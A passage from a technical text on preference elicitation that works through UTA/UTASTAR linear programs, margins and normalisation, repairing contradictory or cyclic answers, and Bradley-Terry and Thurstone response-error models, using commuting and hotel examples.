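The solution in the published example sets w₁₁ = 0.5, w₂₁ = 0.05, w₂₃ = 0.05 and w₃₃ = 0.4, and everything else to 0. The four increments add up to 1, as the normalisation requires. The utilities follow from the formulas above:

| Outcome | Price | Time | Comfort | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RER | 0.5 | 0.05 + 0.05 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Metro 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.55 |
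| Metro 2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Bus | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Taxi | 0 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.45 |

The order matches the commuter's. The gaps are 0.05, 0, 0.05 and 0.05, so every constraint holds exactly and the total slack is zero.

The marginal functions look odd, however. Lowering the price from 30 to 16 adds half of the total utility, but lowering it from 16 to 2 adds nothing. A certain seat is worth 0.4, but a great chance of a seat is worth the same as no chance. The ranking gives no evidence that the commuter thinks this way. The steps arise because the algorithm returns a corner of the polyhedron. At a corner of a program with five constraints, at most five unknowns can be positive, so at least three of the eight increments must be zero whatever the commuter's tastes. Other functions also fit the ranking with zero slack, some with very different weights.

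### Why the program needs a margin and a normalisation

Suppose the linear program includes neither a minimum margin for strict preferences nor a normalization of the utility scale. Each strict preference then requires only that one utility be no lower than another. Setting all the increments to zero gives every outcome a utility of 0 and satisfies every constraint with zero slack. Since total slack cannot be negative, this constant function is an optimal solution for any answers, even contradictory ones. It is useless because it makes every outcome equally good.

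Normalisation excludes the constant function but still allows all the outcomes the principal has judged to have the same utility. This happens in the commuting example when w₁₁ and w₃₃ are 0.5 and all the other increments are 0. The RER, both Metros and the bus each get 0.5 for price, and the taxi gets 0.5 for comfort, so all five utilities are equal. With δ = 0, this function satisfies every constraint but reproduces none of the commuter's strict preferences. *AOS4*, a short teaching note on UTA, includes a normalisation but no margin. That is correct for its judgements, which state only that one outcome is at least as good as another, but anyone who adapts it to strict preferences needs to add δ.

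A margin alone works if the answers are consistent. With δ = 0.05, a constant function would need a total slack of 0.20 to reproduce the commuter's ranking, so any function that fits without slack beats it. But the size of δ then has no meaning, because multiplying every increment by 20 turns a margin of 0.05 into 1. If the answers conflict, shrinking the whole function also makes every violation smaller, so a nearly flat function may have the lowest total slack. With both conditions in place, δ is a fixed fraction of the distance between the worst and the best combination of levels.

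### How the margin changes the answer

A margin of δ = 0.05 requires neighbours in the ranking to differ in utility by at least a twentieth of the full range, although the commuter has said nothing about the size of any gap. Beuthe and Scannella (1996), in *Applications comparées des méthodes d'analyse multicritère UTA*, observe that δ can influence the solution and advise starting with a small value.

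Normalisation also limits how large δ can be. Despotis and Yannacopoulos (1990), in *Méthode d'estimation d'utilités additives concaves en programmation linéaire multiobjectifs*, suggest an upper bound of 1/Q, where Q is the number of distinct ranks. The commuter's ranking has four, so the bound is 0.25. The true limit is 1/3, because four ranks have only three gaps between them and the full range is 1. With fifty distinct ranks and δ = 0.05, the 49 gaps would need a range of at least 2.45, so every utility function would need slack.

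At δ = 1/3, exactly one function fits the commuter's ranking without slack. It has w₁₁ = w₂₂ = w₂₃ = 1/3 and gives the RER a utility of 1, the Metros 2/3, the bus 1/3 and the taxi 0. Comfort has a weight of 0 in this function and 0.4 in the published solution, even though the commuter's answers are the same in both cases.

Beuthe and Scannella propose a variant that uses this effect by treating δ as an unknown and maximising it, which makes the smallest gap between neighbouring outcomes as large as possible. They report that this greatly reduces the range of possible solutions, and for the commuter it leaves only one. This is convenient for an analyst who needs a single function, but the extra precision comes from the maximisation rule, and a principal who regards two of the outcomes as nearly equal could reasonably object to that rule.

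The minimum total slack for the commuter's ranking is zero up to δ = 1/3 and 3δ − 1 above it. Despotis and Yannacopoulos found in experiments that the minimum total slack is a linear function of δ, which is true here only above 1/3. At δ = 0.4 the minimum is 0.2, and one optimal function gives the RER a utility of 1, the Metros 0.8, the bus 0.4 and the taxi 0. The gap between the RER and the Metros is 0.2 smaller than δ, and the slack makes up the difference. The function still ranks all five outcomes correctly.

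### How the breakpoints change the answer

Suppose the analyst removes the breakpoints and uses a straight line for each attribute, treating the four comfort levels as evenly spaced. The tie between the two Metros then determines the weight of comfort relative to price. Metro 1 costs 2 more than Metro 2, which is 1/14 of the price range, and its comfort is two thirds of the way up the scale. The two effects cancel out only if the weight of comfort is 3/28 of the weight of price.

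A straight-line function can still reproduce the ranking. With δ = 0.05, the weight of price can range from about 0.34 to 0.77, but the weight of comfort can't exceed about 0.08. The published solution could give comfort a weight of 0.4 because its price curve is flat between 16 and 2. The Metros' difference in price is then worth nothing, and so is the difference between no chance of a seat and a great chance. The extra value of a certain seat, which only the taxi offers, can be almost any size.

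Suppose the commuter now hears of a shared taxi that costs 16, takes 30 minutes and guarantees a seat. The table below compares three functions that all reproduce the original ranking with zero slack. For the straight lines, it uses the largest margin they allow, 0.168.

| Function | Price | Time | Comfort | Utility of RER | Utility of shared taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published solution, δ = 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
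| Same breakpoints, δ = 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Straight lines, δ = 0.168 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.44 |

The published solution makes the shared taxi by far the best way to travel. The second function puts it level with the bus, and every straight-line function that fits puts it below both Metros. Fit to the original ranking alone gives an analyst no grounds for choosing among them.

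UTA usually divides each scale into equal intervals. Despotis and Yannacopoulos set the number of breakpoints according to how the outcomes are spread along the scale. The spread matters in the commuting example, where four of the five prices lie between 2 and 6 but the only breakpoint inside the price range is at 16. The first price increment therefore only separates the taxi from the other options.

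There can also be almost as many unknowns as judgements. Beuthe and Scannella tested UTA on Belgian road projects, using a known linear function in place of a human principal. Six attributes with five breakpoints each left 23 unknown utilities, and they chose 25 reference projects, which they considered statistically enough for that many parameters. That reasoning suits ordinary regression, where each observation gives a number, but a strict preference gives only an inequality, and they still had to deal with multiple solutions. Choosing the projects well helps to some extent. Beuthe and Scannella (2001) recommend a fractional factorial plan, a small selection from all the combinations of levels that varies the attributes independently of one another. The road study had 15,625 possible combinations.

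### LINMAP, UTA, UTASTAR and the pairwise version

The program above is UTASTAR, an improved version of UTA that Siskos and Yannacopoulos published in 1985. It differs from related methods mainly in the curves it fits and where it places the slack variables.

| Method | Judgements | Marginal functions | Slack variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINMAP | Pairs | Parabolas around an ideal point | One per comparison |
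| UTA | A ranking | Monotone and piecewise linear | One per outcome |
| UTASTAR | A ranking | Monotone and piecewise linear | Two per outcome |
| Pairwise UTA | Pairs | Monotone and piecewise linear | One per comparison, with a weight |

LINMAP, the oldest of the four, assumes that the principal has an ideal level tᵢ of every attribute and prefers outcomes closer to it. It measures closeness by the weighted squared distance

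D(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ(aᵢ − tᵢ)²

in which both the weights and the ideal levels are unknown. Multiplying two unknowns together is not linear, but LINMAP avoids the difficulty by treating the product vᵢ = wᵢtᵢ as an unknown in its own right. When we compare two outcomes, the terms in tᵢ² cancel:

D(b) − D(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ(bᵢ² − aᵢ²) − 2Σᵢ vᵢ(bᵢ − aᵢ).

This is linear in wᵢ and vᵢ, and the ideal level is vᵢ/wᵢ. Suppose a hotel guest prefers a room at 18 °C to an otherwise identical one at 25 °C. This preference requires 301w − 14v ≥ 0, so the ideal temperature is at most 21.5 °C, halfway between the two.

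Each comparison has its own slack variable, and the program minimises their sum. Setting every w and v to zero would again fit everything, so LINMAP requires the sum of D(b) − D(a) over all comparisons to equal a fixed positive number. In simulations, LINMAP recovered the true weights and ideal point on average, and it still performed satisfactorily when about 20 per cent of the comparisons were wrong. It can handle attributes such as temperature without splitting the scale, but every marginal function must be a parabola with its peak at the ideal level.

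Jacquet-Lagreze and Siskos removed that restriction in UTA by letting each marginal function be any non-decreasing piecewise-linear curve, fitted to a ranking. But they gave each outcome a single slack variable, which could only raise its utility. Suppose a function gives the outcomes ranked first to fourth utilities of 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45, and gives the one ranked fifth 0.62. With δ = 0.05, raising the first four above the fifth takes 0.22 each, or 0.88 altogether. Lowering the fifth to 0.40 would take only 0.22. Because UTA counts the error of overrating one low-ranked outcome several times, the program may distort the marginal functions to reduce the total slack.

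UTASTAR fixed this by adding the second slack variable. It also made the increments the unknowns, whereas UTA had used the utilities at the breakpoints and needed a separate monotonicity constraint for each step. According to Siskos's slides, in experiments on a variety of data, UTASTAR needed fewer iterations than UTA, its rankings agreed better with the original ones, and its total slack was lower. The better agreement is more informative than the lower slack, because UTASTAR's minimum slack can't be higher than UTA's. Any solution of UTA becomes a solution of UTASTAR if the new slack variables are zero.

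Neither method can handle a principal who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A's corrected utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible. With a positive margin, the linear program therefore has no solution, however large the slack variables are.

The pairwise version of UTA therefore attaches the slack to the comparison, as LINMAP does. In the form that Siskos gives in his slides, the constraint for a preference for a over b is

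u(a) − u(b) + z_ab ≥ 0

and the program minimises the sum of λ_ab × z_ab, where the weight λ_ab expresses how much confidence the analyst places in that judgement. The right-hand side contains no margin, so equal utilities for A, B and C would satisfy the cycle at no cost and conceal the contradiction. Putting δ in place of the 0 makes the violations add up to at least 3δ. If the first two judgements have a weight of 3 and the last a weight of 1, it is cheapest to put the whole violation on the last, at a cost of 3δ. Sharing it equally would cost 7δ. The fitted function then keeps A above B and B above C.

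UTASTAR's per-outcome slack is still useful when the error is in an outcome itself, for example because the analyst recorded the wrong price for it. A single correction then fixes every comparison involving that outcome, whereas the pairwise version needs a separate correction for each comparison.

### What zero and positive total slack mean

Zero total slack means that at least one function of the assumed form, with the chosen breakpoints, reproduces every judgement with at least the chosen margin. It doesn't show that the function is correct or unique. Beuthe and Scannella point out that infinitely many functions will generally fit, and that they may differ considerably.

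Positive total slack means that no such function exists. The cause may be a mistake, a real departure from additivity or an excessive margin. Solving the program again with a smaller δ shows whether the margin is the cause. For the commuter, the total slack is 0.2 at δ = 0.4 but zero once δ falls to 1/3. If the slack reaches zero only at δ = 0, the function can fit the preferences only by turning some strict ones into ties.

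The total slack is also a poor guide to how well the function ranks the outcomes. Despotis and Yannacopoulos note that an outcome can have positive slack and still be in the right order. The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's τ, which is 1 when every pair is in the same order in both and −1 when every pair is reversed. In ten test problems with ten rankings each, Despotis and Yannacopoulos required all the marginal functions to be concave and compared the results with ordinary UTASTAR. Although extra constraints can never reduce the total slack, τ rose in 18 per cent of cases, while it fell in 62 per cent and stayed the same in the rest. τ depends on both where the errors fall and their total size. The number of reversed pairs can be minimised directly, but this requires a yes-or-no unknown for each pair, so the problem is no longer an ordinary linear program.

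When the total is positive, Greco and colleagues say the analyst can add linear pieces to some of the marginal functions, ask the principal to revise the ranking, or accept a function that comes close enough. A French furniture maker took the third option in a case that Siskos described in 1983. The company sold through 666 shops and wanted to choose 150 of them for a new range. Its managing director ranked 50 shops that he knew well, and seven sales representatives assessed the shops on most of the twelve attributes. Siskos thought that combining so many people's perceptions made a perfect fit impossible.

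He tried several values of δ and kept 0.005 because it gave the highest τ. The minimum total slack was 1.872, an average of about 0.037 per shop, which is more than seven times the margin. τ was 0.36, which he converts into 68 per cent of the ranking information restored, compared with 50 per cent for a ranking unrelated to the director's. The 68 per cent is probably slightly too high, because he chose δ by its fit to the same 50 shops. Two attributes, annual turnover and one measure of the dealer's dynamism, had 84 per cent of the weight. The company used the function to rank all 666 shops within their sales areas. Its commercial director and representatives then changed the order slightly to allow for competition between neighbouring shops and for customers who might take offence.

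## Handling contradictory answers

The furniture maker's function reproduced only part of the managing director's ranking, and the analyst couldn't tell why from the size of the slack. Besides a mistake or non-additive preferences, Greco and colleagues mention preferences that are unstable or depend on an attribute the analyst hasn't recorded. It helps to look for the cause before changing anything, because a mistake can be fixed by asking the question again, while non-additive preferences require a different function.

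### Slips, cycles and the wrong kind of function

*Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that people who face the same risky choice again choose the same option about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. If a principal errs independently and at the same rate on every question, this means that 8 to 15 per cent of single answers are wrong. Thirty answers would then contain two to four mistakes on average, and the chance of no mistakes would be below 8 per cent.

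Most of these mistakes don't produce a contradiction, so consistent answers may still contain errors. Suppose the principal's true order is A, B, C, and the analyst asks about all three pairs. If the principal reverses A and B by mistake, the answers give the consistent order B, A, C. Reversing B and C gives A, C, B, which is also consistent. Only a mistake about A and C leads to a cycle, in which A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A.

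A person who contradicts an earlier answer may have changed their mind rather than made a mistake. Lambert points out in *The Nature of Preferences* that preferences drift, even while someone is labelling a long series of examples, although the usual models treat the labels as independent. Preferences can also vary with circumstances, so a principal who wants a quiet room before a presentation and a central one on holiday may give opposite answers that are both truthful. Chen and Liu distinguish this case from response error, and their own model assumes a single unchanging utility function. The secretary in this example should record the purpose of each trip, because averaging the answers would suit neither kind of trip.

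The analyst can check whether the form of the function is the problem by refitting the answers with a separate utility for every outcome. If this table of utilities can't reproduce the answers, they contain a cycle, and no utility function of any form will fit. If the table fits but the additive function doesn't, the cause is a slip in answering or one of the assumptions behind the additive function.

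The hotel example from the start shows the difference. No additive function could reproduce the principal's three original answers together with a fourth that put central with breakfast above quiet with breakfast. A table can reproduce all four with the order

central with breakfast, quiet with breakfast, quiet only, central only, breakfast only.

If utility is additive, the fourth answer conflicts with the first, which ranked the option that is only quiet above the one that is only central. The natural next step is to repeat both questions. If the principal gives the same answers again, breakfast probably affects how much the principal minds noise, and the analyst needs a utility function that allows attributes to interact.

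### A cycle of three answers

Suppose the principal prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The analyst sets the margin δ at 0.05 and gives each comparison its own slack variable:

u(A) − u(B) + z_AB ≥ 0.05

u(B) − u(C) + z_BC ≥ 0.05

u(C) − u(A) + z_CA ≥ 0.05

When we add the three lines, the utilities cancel and leave z_AB + z_BC + z_CA ≥ 0.15. So no utility function can bring the total slack below 0.15, but many reach that minimum.

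| u(A) | u(B) | u(C) | z_AB | z_BC | z_CA | Total slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Giving all three outcomes equal utility produces the same total penalty, 0.15, as reversing any one answer. The total is higher only if some outcome's utility is more than 0.05 above that of the outcome it beat, as in the last row. On a graph of the two gaps u(A) − u(B) and u(B) − u(C), the optimal utility functions fill a triangle, with equal utilities at its centre and the three reversals at its corners.

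An algorithm that moves from corner to corner will therefore return one of the reversals. Which one it returns may depend on a trivial detail, such as the order in which the analyst typed the constraints. The output looks like a definite ranking, although the answers don't support it any more than the other two.

Slack variables attached to outcomes, as in UTASTAR, can't repair the cycle however large they are, because adding the constraints around the cycle cancels both the slack and the utilities, leaving 0 ≥ 0.15. Greco and colleagues also attach slack to outcomes, but they avoid the problem by assuming that the principal's judgements are transitive. We can't rely on that assumption when we collect comparisons separately.

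Further answers may settle the matter. Suppose the principal also prefers A to D and D to C. The answers now form two cycles, one through B and one through D, and both include the preference for C over A. Violating that preference alone still costs 0.15, while making all four outcomes equal costs 0.25. Every optimal function now puts A 0.10 above C, with B and D halfway between them.

### Dropping the fewest answers

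Total slack depends on the size of the violations, and a fitted function with the lowest total may still fail to reproduce every answer in a cycle, as the equal utilities do. An analyst who wants to keep as many answers as possible can count violations instead. Greco and colleagues add a variable v for each comparison that can only be 0 or 1, and replace the constraint for a over b with

u(a) − u(b) + M·v_ab ≥ δ

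where M is a number large enough to make the constraint hold automatically when v_ab is 1. On a utility scale from 0 to 1 with δ = 0.05, any M of at least 1.05 will do. A judgement that two outcomes are equally good needs two inequalities, which share one v. Minimising the sum of the v's gives the smallest number of judgements the analyst must drop before a compatible function exists. Because it combines ordinary unknowns with yes-or-no ones, this is a mixed-integer program.

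There is often more than one smallest set. To find another, the analyst adds a constraint that prevents the program from dropping that whole set again, and solves again. For the cycle of A, B and C, the first solution might drop the preference for A over B. The added constraint sets v_AB to 0, so the next solution drops one of the other two answers, and a third run drops the last one. With the two extra answers about D, the only smallest set contains just the preference for C over A. In the hotel example, the analyst can drop either the first answer or the fourth, so there are two smallest sets.

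Greco and colleagues recommend showing these sets to the principal as alternative ways of removing the contradiction. That seems right, because the program can find the smallest repair but cannot determine which answer was the mistake. In the hotel example, the principal may reject both repairs and stand by all four answers, which would be a good reason to drop the additivity assumption.

The principal can also say in advance which answers are most certain. Greco and colleagues describe a version of their method that groups the judgements by confidence and adds them one level at a time, starting with the most certain. If adding a level leaves no compatible utility function, the analyst uses only the levels above it. This follows the principal's own view of which answers are most certain, but it discards that whole level and everything below it, including answers that conflict with nothing.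 The analyst could keep some of them by dropping only the fewest answers in that level needed to make a compatible function possible again.

Finding the order that violates the fewest comparisons is NP-hard, even when the principal has compared every pair, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. This is rarely an obstacle with a few dozen answers. If dropping three of thirty answers makes the rest consistent, the analyst could try every set of up to three, which takes at most 4,526 linear programs. The difficulty becomes serious with thousands of comparisons and many contradictions.

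### Tolerating a bounded error

If the principal does not want to withdraw any answer, Greco and colleagues limit the total slack to somewhat above the minimum and consider all the functions that stay within that limit. They acknowledge that some of these functions will contradict at least one of the answers. The conclusions the analyst can draw depend on the limit.

With slack allowed on each comparison, the five answers about A, B, C and D require a total slack of at least 0.15. If the total is limited to 0.20, A is better than C under every permitted function, by between 0.05 and 0.15. If the limit is 0.30, some permitted functions put C above A. The answers don't determine the right limit, so the analyst should report the largest one at which a recommendation still holds. In this example, A is better than C for any limit below 0.25.

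### Splitting the answers into a utility part and a cyclic part

Least squares can also handle cycles. The analyst codes each answer as a lead of 1 for the preferred outcome, then finds the utilities whose differences match those leads with the smallest sum of squared errors. The fitted differences are the utility part of the answers, and the remainder is the cyclic part. In the cyclic part, each outcome's leads over others balance their leads over it, so this part ranks no outcome above another overall. This split, called a Hodge decomposition, is unique. The analyst can find it by solving a system of linear equations, so it remains practical for data sets where counting violations is too slow.

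For the cycle of A, B and C, the best-fitting utilities are all equal, and the cyclic part accounts for all of the principal's answers. For the full set of five answers, including those about D, least squares puts A half a unit above C, with B and D tied halfway between. The mixed-integer program gives the same order after dropping the preference for C over A.

For a bare cycle of three preferences, least squares treats the three outcomes as equally good and gives up all three preferences. Dropping the fewest answers keeps two preferences, but the analyst has to choose arbitrarily which one to drop unless the principal helps. If the analyst must act without asking again, treating the outcomes as equal seems safer because it doesn't invent a ranking.

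A cyclic part can appear even when the answers are consistent. Suppose the principal prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, and the analyst codes each preference as a difference of 1. Least squares places adjacent outcomes 2/3 of a unit apart, so A leads C by 4/3. The errors of 1/3 form a small cycle that accounts for a ninth of the total sum of squares. This cycle arises only because the analyst coded the preference for A over C as no stronger than the other two.

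The method also helps distinguish a cycle from a badly chosen function. When the analyst fits an additive function by least squares, the squared error divides exactly into a cyclic part, which no utility function can remove, and the extra error from requiring additivity. In the hotel example, a table of utilities reproduces all four leads without error, so the cyclic part is zero. The best additive function gives quiet and a central location 2 units each and breakfast 1, and its squared error is 2, out of 4 for the answers as a whole. All of this error comes from requiring additivity, although the calculation can't rule out a slip in one of the four answers as the cause.

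### Treating mistakes as random

The earlier repairs keep, drop or adjust individual answers. A response error model instead assigns a probability to each possible answer. It assumes that the principal perceives each outcome's value as its true utility plus a random error and chooses the outcome that seems better, so mistakes are more likely when the two utilities are close.

The model that L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927 uses normally distributed errors. If each impression has an independent error with standard deviation s, the probability of choosing a over b is

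P(a over b) = Φ([u(a) − u(b)] / (s√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, uses

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[u(a) − u(b)]/σ))

where σ measures how erratic the answers are. Chen and Liu derive this formula from errors that follow a Gumbel distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but has slightly heavier tails. As σ approaches 0 the better outcome always wins, and as σ grows every choice approaches a coin toss.

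Random error alone produces many cycles. Suppose a principal whose true order is A, B, C chooses A over B 75 per cent of the time and B over C 75 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then implies 90 per cent for A over C. If the principal answers each question once, the chance that the three answers form a cycle in either direction is about 11 per cent. A single cycle is therefore weak evidence that the principal's preferences are really circular, and showing that would take repeated answers. If, over many repetitions, the principal chose A over B, B over C and C over A 75 per cent of the time each, no Bradley–Terry utilities could match those rates.

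### Hinge loss and logistic loss

The analyst usually fits the Bradley–Terry model by finding the utilities that make the observed answers most probable. This is the same as minimising the logistic loss, which is the sum of −ln P over the answers, where P is the probability the model assigns to each answer. Developers of AI systems use this loss to train reward models from human comparisons.

Total slack is a loss of the same general kind. For a comparison in which the chosen outcome leads by d, the smallest slack that satisfies the constraint is δ − d if d is less than the margin δ, and 0 otherwise. Machine-learning researchers call this the hinge loss. The table sets both δ and σ to 1 and includes the squared error from the section before last for comparison.

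| Utility of chosen outcome minus utility of rejected outcome | Hinge loss | Logistic loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| −2 | 3 | 2.13 | 9 |

The hinge loss is zero for every lead of at least 1, so it treats leads of 2 and 4 the same. The logistic loss keeps falling as the lead grows, but more and more slowly. When the function badly contradicts an answer, both losses grow roughly in proportion to the size of the error, which limits the influence of a single mistaken answer. Squared error grows much faster. It also penalises a lead of 2 as heavily as a tie, because each answer is coded as a lead of exactly 1.

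For the cycle of A, B and C, the hinge loss with a margin of 1 totals 3 both for equal utilities and for a ranking that reverses one answer and puts neighbours one unit apart. The logistic loss is 2.08 for equal utilities and 2.75 for that ranking. Equal utilities are its only minimum, so the arbitrary choice among corners disappears. With the logistic loss, the problem is no longer a linear program, but it remains convex and ordinary software can solve it reliably.

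In a toy experiment, a small neural network learned utilities from comparisons of items in a list by minimising the logistic loss. With error-free answers, its loss was close to zero after 20,000 training steps, and the utilities of successive items were roughly evenly spaced. The comparisons contained no information about the spacing, so it must have come from the network and its training. When 10 per cent of the choices were random, the network still recovered the right order. But if the random choices were coin tosses, only about 5 per cent of the answers were wrong, fewer than the consistency figures for real people suggest.

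When the experimenter made some of the preferences circular, the network still approximated the utilities reasonably well, but its estimates for the items in the loop were close together. This agrees with the calculation for A, B and C. The close estimates may reflect a principal who values those items almost equally and hesitates between them, but a principal who holds firmly to a circular preference would produce the same result.

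A network is also more than such a small problem needs. A table with one number per item would be easier to fit, but a network can predict utilities for items that resemble those the principal has compared.

### How choice rates create spacing

A response error model can show how large the differences in utility are, which a single ranking can't. In the Bradley–Terry model with σ = 1, the difference in utility is the logarithm of the odds. If the principal chooses A over B 75 per cent of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the difference is ln 3, or about 1.10. A rate of 90 per cent gives odds of 9 to 1 and a difference of ln 9, or about 2.20.

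| Choice rate | Difference with Bradley–Terry error | Multiple of the 75% difference | Multiple with normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2 | 1.90 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 4.18 | 3.45 |

The inferred spacing between utilities depends on the assumed distribution of the errors. Choosing one option over another 90 per cent of the time implies twice the utility difference of choosing it 75 per cent of the time under Bradley–Terry, but 1.90 times under Thurstone's model. The two models disagree more as choices become more certain, which is also where mistakes are rarest and a small sample is least informative.

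The spacing between the inferred utilities depends partly on the choice of model, which one person's answers can't settle in practice. If the principal chooses A over B and B over C 75 per cent of the time each, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 90 per cent of the time, and Thurstone's model predicts 91.1 per cent. To separate these predictions by two standard errors, the analyst would have to ask about A and C about 2,800 times, even if the other rates were already known. That is too many questions to ask one person.

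Someone may often give contradictory answers when comparing two similar hotels because the difference hardly matters to them, or because the descriptions are hard to read. The model infers a small difference in utility in both cases unless the analyst lets the noise level σ vary from question to question.

### When the answers are too consistent

These models are designed to handle contradictory answers, and they fail to give a finite estimate when every answer is consistent. Suppose the principal compares A and B once and chooses A. The more A's utility exceeds B's, the more probable that answer is. No finite difference maximises this probability, so the estimated difference grows without limit. The same happens if the principal compares them ten times and chooses A every time.

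The same happens with a whole set of consistent answers. Chen and Liu fix the utility scale from 0 to 1, so in their model σ shrinks towards zero. They show that if some permitted utility function agrees with every choice, and strictly with at least one, the estimate of 1/σ rises to the upper limit set by the analyst, or diverges if there is no limit. Short questionnaires often produce one answer per pair and no contradictions, so the analyst must add something to the likelihood.

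Capping 1/σ is enough to produce a fitted function, but the cap affects which function that is. When every answer is a strict preference and some function can reproduce them all, a very high cap makes the loss depend almost entirely on the smallest gap in utility between a preferred option and the one ranked below it. The fitted function then approaches one that makes this smallest gap as large as possible, which is the rule Beuthe and Scannella proposed for choosing among the solutions of a linear program. The answers provide no more information about the size of the gaps when they are fitted with the statistical model than when they are used in the linear program.

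A Bayesian prior is a more open way to supply what the answers lack. Before asking anything, the analyst states how large the differences are likely to be, for instance with a normal distribution centred on zero. If the standard deviation of this prior is τ and the principal has chosen A over B k times out of k, the most probable difference d satisfies

k / (1 + e^d) = d / τ²

with σ again equal to 1. The solution is always finite.

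| Standard deviation of the prior | Most probable difference after 1 answer | Implied choice rate | Most probable difference after 10 answers | Implied choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 60% | 1.63 | 84% |
| 2 | 1.04 | 74% | 2.65 | 93% |

After one answer, the estimate depends more on the prior than on what the principal said. Doubling the prior's standard deviation more than doubles the estimated difference. After ten answers, the prior's influence is smaller but still visible. The analyst should therefore try several priors and see whether the recommended outcome changes. Past data from other people can help set the prior if the principal is similar to them.

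A full Bayesian analysis keeps the whole range of plausible utilities, which shows how uncertain each difference in utility is. Chen and Liu note that most work of this kind considers a finite number of outcomes, because the calculation becomes much harder when the utility function can take any shape.

### Estimating utility and error together

Chen and Liu estimate the principal's utility function and σ together. Their principal chooses between lotteries over sums of money, and they look for a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, meaning one whose expected value ranks lotteries. They add an independent Gumbel error to each lottery's expected utility, which gives the Bradley–Terry formula in terms of expected utilities.

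They don't assume a particular formula for the utility curve, but the curve has to rise with money, bend downwards (so the principal dislikes risk) and never be steeper than a chosen slope. The answers depend only on the utilities of payoffs that occur in the lotteries, so a curve with straight segments between those payoffs fits as well as any other. Multiplying the unknown utilities by the unknown 1/σ would make the problem hard to solve, so they treat each product as a single unknown, which makes both the loss and the constraints convex. After solving, they divide by the value at the top of the scale to recover the utilities and σ separately.

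An infinite best estimate of σ is a sign that the answers make no sense together. It occurs when no permitted utility function gives the chosen lotteries a higher total expected utility than the rejected ones, and the fitted model then treats the choices as pure chance. For example, suppose a person chooses lottery A over B, B over C, and C over A, and gives no other answers. Each lottery is chosen once and rejected once, so the totals are equal under every utility function.

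Their error bounds apply to the utilities divided by σ. With N payoffs and K comparisons, the error at the payoffs is at most a constant times √(N/K). For the whole curve, the bound is of order 1/N + √(N/K), where 1/N accounts for the error from drawing straight segments between payoffs. Adding payoffs therefore makes the curve more detailed, but it takes more comparisons to keep the bound at the payoffs from growing. With N fixed, halving that bound takes four times as many comparisons.

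These rates apply only if the lotteries differ in enough ways to identify every utility. If the questions repeat or combine earlier ones, some utilities may remain undetermined no matter how many answers the principal gives.

The theory shows that the estimates converge, but its bounds are of little use for a short questionnaire. With ten payoffs, thirty comparisons and a cap of 1 on 1/σ, the total error (the square root of the summed squared errors) can't exceed 3 under these restrictions, yet the bound is above 18. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the cap and is larger than 10⁸⁷ at the cap of 100 that Chen and Liu use in their experiments.

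The experiments used a simulated principal with a known exponential utility curve for sums up to $100,000. Chen and Liu generated random pairs of lotteries, each with up to three payoffs, and averaged the results over 30 runs. With 50 payoffs and between 50 and 5,000 comparisons, the errors fell towards zero when Chen and Liu estimated σ from the answers. When they fixed σ at a tenth or ten times its true value, more answers made little difference. Requiring the curve to rise and bend downwards also reduced the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy. The limit on the slope had little effect because they set it so high.

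The following figures come from their test with 200 payoffs and show the largest error at any payoff.

| Comparisons | Lotteries that leave some utilities undetermined | Lotteries varied enough to identify all utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.481 | 0.407 |
| 400 | 0.384 | 0.288 |
| 600 | 0.328 | 0.217 |
| 800 | 0.254 | 0.175 |
| 1,000 | 0.236 | 0.154 |

Varied questions clearly help, but the errors are large. The true values on this scale range only from 0 to 0.1, so even after 1,000 well-chosen comparisons, the largest error is larger than any of them.

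The method needs thousands of answers partly because the simulated principal is so erratic. Chen and Liu set σ to 10 on a utility scale from 0 to 1, so the principal would choose $100,000 over nothing only about 52.5 per cent of the time. Real people are far more consistent, so the method may need many fewer answers from them. The experiments don't show how many, because no human took part.

Chen and Liu also apply the fitted curve to choosing investments and describe the result as robust to both response error and estimation error. In their model, response error adds the same random term to every portfolio the principal considers, so it can't change which one ranks best. The estimation error they allow for covers only different ways to draw the curve between payoffs whose utilities they take as correct. If the answers have led to wrong utilities at those payoffs, the recommended portfolio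 may still be wrong.

They chose the Gumbel distribution partly for convenience, and say that normal errors generally don't lead to a convex problem. But for choices between two options, the logarithm of the cumulative normal distribution is concave, so the same substitution should work for Thurstone's model. An analyst could then fit both models to the same answers and check whether both lead to the same recommendation.

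## Testing the additive assumption and modelling interactions

If the principal gives the same conflicting answers when asked again, the additive form may be wrong. Some sets of answers can't come from any additive function, whatever values it assigns to the attribute levels. The analyst can search for these sets and, after finding one, let the attributes involved interact.

### Answers that add up to a contradiction

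Suppose a guest prefers tea with lemon to tea with milk, but coffee with milk to coffee with lemon. An additive function would have to satisfy

u(tea) + v(lemon) > u(tea) + v(milk)

u(coffee) + v(milk) > u(coffee) + v(lemon).

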